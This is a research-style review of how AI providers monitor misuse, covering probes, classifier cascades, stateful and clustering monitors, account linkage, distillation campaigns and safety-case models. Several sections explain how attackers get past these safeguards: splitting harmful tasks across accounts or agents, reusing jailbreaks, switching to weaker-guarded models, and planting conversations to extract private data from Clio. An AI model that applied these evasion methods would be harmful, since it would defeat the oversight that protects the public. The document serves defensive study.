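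A probe that works while an answer streams is hard to train because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even though an answer can begin harmlessly and turn harmful halfway. If training treated every token in a harmful exchange as harmful, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe's score was highest. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger an alarm.

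They tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red teamers had tried to get CBRN information. With every classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chats, the probe missed about 1.4 per cent of attacks. That was nearly as good as the small language model used as the second classifier, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other, so the probe was more likely than a second language model to catch what the first one missed. The team chose the weights for the average using the same data it tested on, so the result is probably slightly inflated.

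### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by examining only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hardest problem was handling long prompts, because programmers may paste whole codebases into a request. The long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. One probe that instead used the highest score of any token flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts, because among so many tokens a few score high by chance. The team selected a design that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts.

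The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to act as a monitor.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that escalate over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks reworded by a language model | 42.5% | 20.7% |
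| **Harmless use flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The paper combines these figures into one weighted error, which is 2.64 per cent for the probe and 2.04 per cent for Flash, though the probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That makes sense when misuse is rare, but it gives little weight to the quarter of escalating conversations that the probe missed. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

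Their cascade also differs from Anthropic's, which escalates every high score. It accepts requests that score below a lower threshold on the probe, flags those above an upper threshold and sends only those in between to a language model. Sending about 8 per cent of cases to Flash produced a lower error than either monitor alone, and a probe with Flash could beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, however. The team says these findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the recall of those live probes may differ from the test results.

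### Hard and soft interventions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes the company's wider approach to misuse monitoring. A monitor could check the current conversation, including a draft answer that the user has not yet seen. It could also use the user's past conversations, other people's conversations and background information about the user, but this would intrude more on privacy.

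The methods include probes, trained classifiers, prompted language models and human reviewers. Humans are by far the slowest, but they may be harder to exploit, because one jailbreak can work on many language models. Shah and colleagues recommend combining methods that fail in different ways.

Interventions can be hard or soft. A hard intervention blocks the answer or replaces it with a standard reply. A soft intervention gives the model an extra instruction about how to respond, or has a language model rewrite the answer without the harmful part. A provider can also pass the conversation to a weaker model.

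Soft interventions disrupt a harmless user less, so a provider can use them at a lower alarm threshold. An attacker may also learn less from them about what triggered the monitor. Shah and colleagues suggest that switching to a weaker model could let a developer collect data on how malicious users behave. This works only if the weaker model can't do serious harm and the attacker doesn't react to the switch. Rewriting an answer, unlike blocking it, may leave in a detail the attacker needed.

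### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they run

In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported stronger safeguards, including real-time monitoring, because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make biological weapons. The descriptions below are the companies' own claims unless another tester is named.

OpenAI says it runs a two-stage cascade on all conversations with GPT-6 Astra, covering biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity. The first stage is a set of fast classifiers that flag any conversation about these topics, so a biology student's question can reach the second stage even if it doesn't look suspicious. The second stage is a language model trained to reason about safety, which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk content. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds the activation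 check that pauses the answer.

The cascade also blocks some help that has both harmful and legitimate uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted researchers can apply for wider access, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous help. The model itself refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra's biological safeguards and found that the safeguarded system refused 82.9 per cent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent. The refusal rate is similar to recall, but it measures the whole system rather than the monitor alone, because the test counts both outright blocks and cases in which the model gave no substantive answer.

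OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming firms found no cyber or biological jailbreaks that met its severity criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI could use the model's written reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and it found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company says it has added mitigations for them.

Anthropic's most detailed public account of monitoring requests describes the CBRN cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It dates from January 2026, so readers can't tell from it what safeguards the company's newer models have. Anthropic also blocks ransomware requests on its most capable models, as described earlier.

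These cascades focus on fields where a single successful misuse could cause great damage. They aren't designed to catch, for example, a fraudster who asks the model to write a polite payment reminder.

### Requests that are harmless by themselves

A monitor that judges one exchange at a time has nothing to detect when an attacker splits a task into innocent-looking requests. OpenAI acknowledges this in its threat model, which includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

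A monitor could do well on the tests above and still miss an attack in which no single request is harmful. The questions used to test both generations of Constitutional Classifiers were harmful in themselves, although some red teamers tried to break them into innocent-looking parts. The conversations Kramár and colleagues used became explicitly malicious by the end.

For biological weapons, OpenAI replies that one answer is rarely enough. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help when steps fail, and each request gives the safeguards another chance to work. Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument with a simple model, which assumes that an attacker has a 0.6 probability of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful red teamer achieved. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about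 0.6 per cent.

This calculation is probably too favourable to the defence. An attacker can retry a failed step, and the steps aren't independent, because a method that works once may well work again. Partial answers may also be enough for someone with some training. The paper presents the model only as an illustration.

OpenAI's restrictions on dual-use help are a better defence. If a monitor blocks troubleshooting for dangerous viruses whatever the stated purpose, an attacker can't get help with that step by leaving out their intention. This works where an attack depends on a few specialised steps, but it means legitimate researchers have to apply for access.

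Checking each request works less well in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do so much of the same work that a provider can't simply block it. OpenAI therefore says that it assesses cyber risk across whole operations and campaigns, and that its monitors examine more context for high-risk users.

That requires linking requests, which isn't always possible even within one service. OpenAI's misalignment monitor can check certain API requests that carry no lasting conversation identifier, but it can't connect them into one sequence or automatically pause the conversation.

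## Monitors that combine evidence across conversations and accounts

OpenAI reported in 2025 that people applying for remote jobs under false identities had used its models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help, so a single request gave no sign of the fraud. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that a provider has to compare many users' activity to recognise this kind of misuse.

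Weak evidence adds up quickly if a monitor can combine it. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, who sends 20 requests of a kind that attackers send twice as often as other people. If all 20 come from one account, and each counts as independent evidence, they multiply the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the odds roughly even. If the attacker instead sends two requests from each of ten accounts, the odds for each account rise only fourfold, to one in 250,000.

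These two results differ because linkage lets the provider treat the ten accounts as one. But if the provider mistakenly links 20 strangers who each sent one such request, their combined activity looks exactly like the attack.

A provider can link requests by who seems to have sent them, using accounts, payment cards, network addresses and times of use. It can also link them by content, for example when several accounts work on the same unusual piece of software. Content can connect accounts that share no card or address, but it also connects unrelated people who happen to be doing similar work.

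Even if a monitor correctly links all of a person's conversations and accounts, the combined evidence may be ambiguous. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had earlier asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Together, the questions are more worrying than any one of them, but someone interested in shooting could have asked all three.

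### Remembering an account's most suspicious requests

The simplest way to link conversations is by account. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier requests and uses it to assess the current one, and it can do this across an account's conversations. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps against attackers who split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts.

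The test required questions that a well-guarded model refuses and an attacker's own weaker model can't answer, because otherwise the attacker would have no reason to split them up. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 harmful variants of existing test questions. Only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity, remained after filtering for those that strong models answered consistently, Claude refused, and weak models usually got wrong.

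GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, and 18.7 per cent with the best jailbreak. When a weak model split each question, sent the parts to GPT-5 and combined the answers, it got 50.6 per cent right, though some of these were probably lucky guesses because the questions were multiple-choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far fewer of the questions, and the best jailbreaks worked slightly better on it than splitting did. Attackers therefore gain most from splitting a task when the safeguards on individual requests are strong, and improving those safeguards may push more attackers towards splitting tasks.

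Llama Guard 3, which judged one request at a time, barely distinguished the parts of harmful questions from the parts of permitted ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance). Training it on examples of the same attack raised its AUROC to 0.76.

The stateful version keeps up to 30 of an account's most suspicious requests, regardless of age, and gives them to a language model whenever a new request arrives. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on the model's ability to work out what the requests have in common.

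Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because later harmless requests can't push the incriminating ones out of memory. But false positives rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small share of an attacker's activity. Long histories are probably part of the reason, since the 30 most suspicious requests out of 400 will look worse than 30 typical ones even if all 400 are innocent.

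The test may be harder than real use because its harmless users asked only about sensitive biology and cybersecurity, but each attacker had only one account, which makes it easier.

### Grouping requests by content

The online stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 doesn't need to know who sent a request. It groups requests from all users by content, on the theory that the pieces of one attack keep something in common even when the attacker disguises each of them. A request goes through five steps:

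1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation to a point, its embedding, which lies close to those of similar texts.
3. The system compares this point with the centre of every existing cluster of conversations. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
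4. The cluster stores the request and its score, removes duplicates and ranks its entries by suspicion.
5. If the request's own score is high, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicious entries, a second language model reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse the request. All other requests go through.

Let e be the embedding of the new request and cⱼ the centre of cluster j. The system assigns the request to the cluster with the largest product e·cⱼ, or opens a new cluster if that product is below a threshold τ. Accumulated evidence triggers a review when the k highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a second threshold. At least k entries must also score above a set minimum, so one very suspicious conversation can't trigger this kind of review alone.

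In the invented example below, k is 3, the sum must exceed 1.1, and each of the three entries must score at least 0.3. Accounts A, C and E belong to one attacker.

| Request | Account | Score | Cluster | Sum of the cluster's three highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | C | 0.40 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | D | 0.15 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | E | 0.45 | 1 | 1.20 |

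A standard monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would let all five requests through. With this monitor, the fifth triggers a review, and the second model can read it alongside the first and third requests and refuse it. Account D belongs to an engineer whose request, for a similar but innocent task, is now in the same cluster as the attack.

The attacker has already received two answers by then. The method always involves some delay because evidence can't accumulate until several pieces have arrived. In this example, an attack with only two suspicious pieces would trigger a review only if one of them scored high enough by itself.

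Brown and colleagues instruct the second model to treat suspicious steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repeated steps in one session. That makes sense for catching distributed attacks, but many people innocently working on the same problem could also produce this pattern.

The system is fast enough for live traffic because it compares each request only with the cluster centres. If a provider had a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, a new request would need 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Comparing every pair of stored conversations would take about 500 billion. In the tests, about 99 per cent of requests took hardly any longer than with a standard monitor. The delays were mainly in the few requests that went to the second model.

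### How much the online monitor gained

To test it, the team built an attack in which one model holds the overall goal and gives disguised pieces of work to other agents, each in a separate conversation. The tasks were difficult exercises from hacking competitions. The supervising model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of them alone but solved 36.7 per cent when it delegated to GPT-5.2. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught about 20 per cent of these attacks but nearly all of those split up within one conversation.

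The attack solved 90 per cent of the tasks with a stronger supervisor, GLM-5, but GLM-5 solved just as many alone. An attacker who could run such a model privately would have had no reason to use the provider's model for these tasks.

Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into recordings of harmless agents doing coding and web tasks.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
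|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

When there were 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100 than the standard monitor did at the same false positive rate. To catch 85 per cent of campaigns, the standard monitor had to refuse more than twice as many harmless conversations as the stateful one.

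The paper also reports that time to detect fell by about 32 per cent, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. It labels both figures TTD₉₉ but never defines the subscript, and one chart's caption has TTD₉₀ instead. The label suggests a 99th percentile, but that is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, which counts missed campaigns at their full length. The stateful monitor missed 15 per cent of campaigns at this setting, so both the 90th and the 99th percentile would probably fall among those it missed.

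The figure of 37.2 steps comes from a setting at which the standard monitor caught 68.3 per cent of campaigns and the stateful monitor caught 85.0 per cent. Some of the reduction therefore comes from missing fewer campaigns, and the paper doesn't show how much sooner the stateful monitor caught the campaigns that both detected.

Even if an agent needs only minutes for 12 steps, the saving can matter, because the monitor refuses requests automatically.

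Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its internal scores. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user names. They found one weakness that delayed reviews and another that caused false alarms, and the team changed the monitor to reduce both. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise an attack can still complete part of a task.

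### From simulated traffic to real traffic

At a false positive rate of 1.47 per cent, the monitor would refuse 147,000 of the 10 million daily conversations in the earlier example, and at 4.30 per cent it would refuse 430,000. A provider could hardly block users on that scale to stop a few campaigns. Anthropic's cascade for weapons-related requests refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, about one-thirtieth of the lower rate.

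The simulated traffic also probably contained a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. About one conversation in 100 was harmful, compared with one in a million in the earlier example. The stateful monitor's advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic became very large. This is to be expected because a busy cluster contains more harmless requests that happen to score high, which raises the sum of its highest scores even without an attack. A provider would have to raise the threshold as traffic grew, which would make small attacks harder to detect.

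The false positive rate could be higher or lower in practice. The harmless recordings came mostly from ordinary software work and web tasks. Security staff testing their own networks would probably fall into the same clusters as attackers and trigger more false alarms, but someone asking for a recipe is less likely to trigger a false alarm than a coding agent is. The test's rules were also stricter than most providers would want, since they prohibited competition exercises that many students do legitimately.

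A provider could use the clusters to create cases for investigators instead of blocking anyone. Each case would cover many conversations, but there might still be too many cases to review. If the 147,000 conversations fell into clusters of 50, investigators would get 2,940 cases a day, about 25 times what the review team in the earlier example could handle. This figure is only a guess, because the paper reports false positives by conversation, not by cluster.

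The paper states recall only at false positive rates of 1.47 per cent or higher. A provider would need to know how many campaigns the monitor still catches at a rate perhaps 100 times lower. The test could have given a rough answer, because it had as many as 27,200 harmless conversations in one example. If the monitor raised no false alarms among that many, the true rate would probably be below about 0.01 per cent.

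### Access patterns in the Alibaba campaign

A provider can find evidence of some misuse campaigns in account activity, without reading the requests. In 2026, several of the largest campaigns on record involved distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling Claude.

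Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It attributes the largest distillation campaign to operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. According to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

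People disagree about whether conduct of this kind is theft. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique while saying they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The dispute doesn't change the monitoring task, because the provider forbids the conduct and has to recognise it either way.

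Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges and accounts for two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The number of exchanges per account shows how different the campaigns would have appeared in a monitor that checked one account at a time.

| Company accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
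|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on the busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Moonshot AI, over ten days | 5,380 | About 300,000 | About 6 |

A limit on daily volume would probably have caught many of the Alibaba and Zhipu accounts, although programmers who run agents can also make hundreds of requests a day. The Moonshot accounts averaged no more daily requests than an ordinary chatbot user. They would have stood out only as a group, for example because their activity rose and fell together or because most of them were in Singapore and Japan.

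The content of requests would have helped detect some of these campaigns more than others. The Alibaba operators put the same instruction in every request, which a monitor could search for across accounts. But Moonshot, according to Anthropic, secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude. Those questions came from real people with ordinary needs, so reading them one by one would have revealed little.

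The campaign linked to Zhipu also shows why monitors have to link activity across all of a provider's models. Its operators first targeted the cyber capabilities of Fable, an Anthropic model more capable than Opus 4.6, but moved to Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defences harder to get past.

### How long the campaign ran

The reporting does not make clear when Anthropic first noticed the Alibaba campaign or when it cut the campaign off, so the time to detection can't be calculated from these figures. An earlier count narrows the range. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld) describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu) dates the letter to 10 June.

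If the two counts describe the same campaign, it ran for at least ten weeks, from 22 April into July, and continued for at least three weeks after Anthropic told two US senators about it. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, about 122 million exchanges, or four-fifths of the later total, came after 5 June.

During those three weeks, Anthropic may have closed accounts as it found them while the operators opened new ones, in which case detection worked but closing accounts did not end the campaign. Or investigators may have traced some of the traffic to Alibaba only afterwards.

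The account numbers are hard to reconcile too. The earlier count includes seven times as many accounts as the later one but less than a fifth as many exchanges. The figure of 3,500 may refer only to the busiest period, or Anthropic may have changed how it decided which accounts belonged to the campaign. Either way, even investigators working with the provider's own records apparently had difficulty determining which accounts were linked.

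### Identity checks

Much of this difficulty arises because an attacker can easily open another account. An identity check can make that harder and help a provider link accounts that belong to the same person.

In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues suggest that providers could borrow from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are. They point out that an attacker who switches accounts may already need another payment card or phone number for each new one, and that frequent switching can create a pattern that a monitor can detect. They leave the design of such checks to others and do not measure how much a check would help.

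Making accounts expensive deters small attackers more than large ones. Suppose an account that passes the check costs $50. A fraudster who needs ten accounts would pay $500, which may make the fraud unprofitable. At the same price, 3,500 accounts would cost $175,000, a modest sum for a large company that wants to train a competing model. A state-backed group could also afford it, and criminals can use stolen identities.

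Resellers further weaken the link between an account and a person. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of reaching Claude through proxy services, which resell access to Western models. These services can route one person's requests through many accounts. As with downstream apps, checking the reseller's identity helps little unless the reseller passes on an identifier for each customer.

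A pseudonymous identifier that an attacker can't easily replace would be enough for a provider to combine a user's requests, without necessarily knowing the user's legal name. The provider could ask for identity documents only from people who want access to its riskiest capabilities. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that without some way to link requests, a monitor cannot provide strong protection while wrongly blocking few requests.

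### Searching past conversations

When a provider doesn't need a decision within seconds, it can analyse many past conversations at once. Anthropic's Clio system does this to study how people use Claude. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) explains how Clio works.

A small language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. An embedding model converts the descriptions to points, and the k-means algorithm groups the points into clusters. The system discards clusters with few conversations or few users. A larger model gives each remaining cluster a title and a two-sentence summary, and another model grades the summary for privacy from 1 to 5, with 3 or more being acceptable.

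Offline analysis can find forms of misuse that nobody has written a rule for, because the clusters come from the conversations themselves. An analyst might notice that hundreds of accounts are asking for nearly identical product reviews. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues mention Clio as a way to detect coordinated abuse, but note that Anthropic had published no quantitative evaluation of it. Clio's recall and false positive rate for misuse are therefore unknown.

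The alarm also comes later than one from an online monitor. If a provider ran the analysis once a week, an average of three and a half days would pass after a conversation before anyone could notice the pattern, which is far too late for a fast break-in.

Clio's privacy protections also limit what it can detect. If it discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, a distributed attack can disappear from the results. The 2026 monitoring study tested attacks that used three to 20 agents, which would appear only if Clio clustered them with a lot of other activity. Clio's summaries also omit identifying details, so an investigator can't use them alone to decide which accounts to close. The provider has to keep a way to trace summaries to the original records.

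### What pooling costs in privacy

A monitor that pools evidence has to keep some people's conversations and use them to judge requests from others. In the online stateful monitor, each cluster stores excerpts from its most suspicious conversations, and the second language model reads them in each review. If misuse is rare, most of these excerpts will come from innocent people whose work resembles an attack. The system may also refuse an innocent person's request partly because of what other people wrote.

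Detecting slow attacks requires keeping records for longer. Suppose someone asks ten questions about a weapon, one every two weeks for 18 weeks. If the provider deletes its records after 30 days, the monitor never has more than three of the questions at once. To compare all ten, the provider would have to keep everyone's records for more than four months, because it doesn't know in advance who the attacker is. It could reduce the intrusion by keeping only scores and embeddings for most users, but the second language model needs the text to judge whether the questions fit together.

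Summarizing conversations doesn't fully protect privacy. Annamalai and colleagues planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and used them to extract the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the synthetic medical chats they targeted.

They reported the weakness to Anthropic before publication. They say the company acknowledged the overall risk from such attacks but commented on how feasible they would be in practice, and said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive content and tighter restrictions on access to Clio. In August 2026, however, Anthropic opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers and published summaries from the pilot. It also commissioned an independent audit, in which the testers could not identify any users or find a violation of the company's threat model.

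The disagreement is about which attackers to plan for. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, might plant conversations designed to expose a particular person. They found that fewer chats were vulnerable as the total number grew, so an attacker might need to plant a very large number in the real system. If so, Anthropic's protection depends mainly on how hard that is. This is less reassuring after the distillation campaigns, whose operators got many millions of exchanges past Anthropic's account controls, by the company's count.

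Annamalai and colleagues doubt that filtering will ever be enough without formal privacy guarantees, which some analysis systems already offer. These guarantees generally limit how much any one person's conversations can change the result. That suits research into how millions of people use a model, but a misuse monitor has to react when one person's conversations are dangerous, so a provider can't simply apply the same protection to it.

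## From alarm to response: how much time is needed

An alarm doesn't hinder an attacker until a person or software acts on it. The table lists the main responses. Its times are order-of-magnitude estimates, not measurements.

| Response | Time to take effect | Cost to harmless users | What it can't undo or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an answer | Seconds or less | One lost answer | Earlier answers, further attempts |
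| Suspend an account | Seconds if automatic, hours or days if a person decides | No access during the suspension | Use of saved answers or other accounts |
| Human review | Minutes per case, plus the queue | A stranger reads the conversation | Anything that happens before the reviewer acts |
| Retrain a classifier | A day to several weeks | Possible new false alarms | Help that attackers already have |
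| Restrict a feature or model | Minutes to switch off, often days to decide | Everyone who relies on it loses it | Use of other models |
| Warn victims | Hours to days | Wasted effort if the warning is false | Thefts that have already happened |
| Tell other providers | Hours to days | One mistake can follow a person to other services | Use of privately run models |
| Tell the authorities | Hours to report, days or weeks for them to act | An innocent person may face an investigation | Harm that comes sooner |

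A provider can combine these responses, for example by blocking an answer at once, suspending the account within the hour and warning a victim the next day. The time margin depends on the response time of the earliest action that hinders the attacker's remaining steps, so a ban doesn't count if the attacker already has the last useful answer.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose responses to misuse escalate. Classifiers reject and log harmful exchanges. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends them, then warns them and finally bans them. A person reads the record if it is bad enough to justify a report to the authorities. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for an attacker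 to afford. Every 24 hours it retrains the model and its classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Whether such a developer responds fast enough depends on how quickly risk grows after a safeguard fails. Clymer, of Redwood Research, and his colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, address this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a set level. Here that level is a threshold, T, for the expected harm that the assistant adds.

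The example concerns attackers with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it. The developer argues that its assistant could raise risk above T only by helping such novices along one path. The developer must then show that its tests don't underestimate this risk, that it can correct a problem within a month, and that it will keep its safeguards in place.

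The tests measure how much time an attacker spends getting past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get them answered in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. Each tester's results form a curve showing the number of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards.

Real bans would keep interrupting the testers, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score for the delay before an attacker could continue. To estimate this delay, a separate team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

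### How the uplift model works

Clymer and colleagues convert these delays into risk with an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. It starts from a time-cost curve, p(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. There are three versions of the curve:

- p_none(t) applies if the developer doesn't release the assistant.
- p_pre(t) applies if the developer releases it without safeguards.
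- p_post(t) applies if the developer releases it with safeguards.

The model also needs f(t), the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend. In each scenario the annual risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage per successful attempt, and the integral runs over all t from zero. The uplift is R_post − R_none.

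Experts estimate p_none directly, and they estimate p_pre with the help of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The developer then derives p_post from

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In this equation, r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered. Q is the number per day that an attacker would make to an assistant without safeguards, so those r requests would take r/Q days. E(r) is the extra time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. The equation assumes that the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The paper treats E(r) as a random variable because some people evade safeguards faster than others, but a fixed value is enough to show the method.

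Suppose, with invented numbers, that Q is two requests a day and that evading the safeguards takes one extra day per request. Sixty requests would take 30 days without safeguards and 90 days with them, because evasion adds E(60) = 60 days. Every attempt takes three times as long with the safeguards, so p_post(90) = p_pre(30).

| Days the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | p_none | p_pre | p_post |
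|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 180 | 10% | 4% | 20% | 6% |

The last column follows from p_pre at 10, 30 and 60 days. An attacker has no chance of succeeding within ten days, because success takes at least two weeks. The example sets p_pre(60) at 6 per cent.

With ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the risk without the assistant is 10 × $100 million × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.04) = $7 million a year. The same calculation gives $62 million for the unguarded assistant and $12 million for the guarded one, so the uplift is $55 million without safeguards and $5 million with them. If T is $10 million, the developer can release only the guarded version.

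The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre where its definitions require p_none, which must be a misprint. As printed, the formula would give an uplift of 12 − 62 = −$50 million in the example, and any effective safeguard would make the assistant look safer than having no assistant.

Even with the correction, very strong safeguards can produce a negative uplift estimate. If each request took four extra days, an attempt would take nine times as long, and even an attacker with 180 days would have at most a 2 per cent chance of success. But that attacker could stop using the assistant and have a 4 per cent chance. A developer can avoid this error by setting p_none as the minimum value of p_post.

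The choice of baseline matters too, because p_none includes whatever help attackers can get from other companies' models. If a competitor released an equally capable model without safeguards, p_none would rise to about p_pre, and the first developer's uplift would fall to about zero even though the world had become more dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues describe their method as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list six assumptions and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, they assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Attackers who split a request into harmless-looking parts violate this assumption, but the red team can split requests too, so the tests should capture some of the effect. They also assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful if attackers share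 jailbreaks.

### When the safeguards suddenly fail

After release, far more people look for jailbreaks than any red team could include, so the developer keeps testing. If the developer forecasts from these tests that risk will exceed the threshold T, it has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case to check whether a month is short enough. Attempts start at random dates. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers already partway through keep their progress. In the invented example, an attacker facing safeguards has a 2 per cent chance of success on day 90, the same as an attacker with an unguarded assistant on day 30. If the jailbreak appears on day 90, the first attacker continues along the unguarded curve and reaches 6 per cent a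 month later, instead of about 3 per cent with safeguards.

Averaged over many runs, the risk rises after the jailbreak and eventually levels off at a higher value. In the published example it crosses T after three months, so a one-month response would be fast enough. But the paper calls the one-month period arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the simulation's parameters. The risk would cross T sooner if it started closer to T or if attackers needed less time to succeed.

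The three months start when the jailbreak appears, not when the alarm goes off. If the developer needs one month to respond, it has about two months to discover the jailbreak. The paper is inconsistent about what that one month covers. Its main claim counts from when the developer identifies the rising risk, but a footnote includes the time needed to notice it. If the month starts at identification, a jailbreak that circulated privately for nine weeks would leave the developer only about as much time as it needs to respond.

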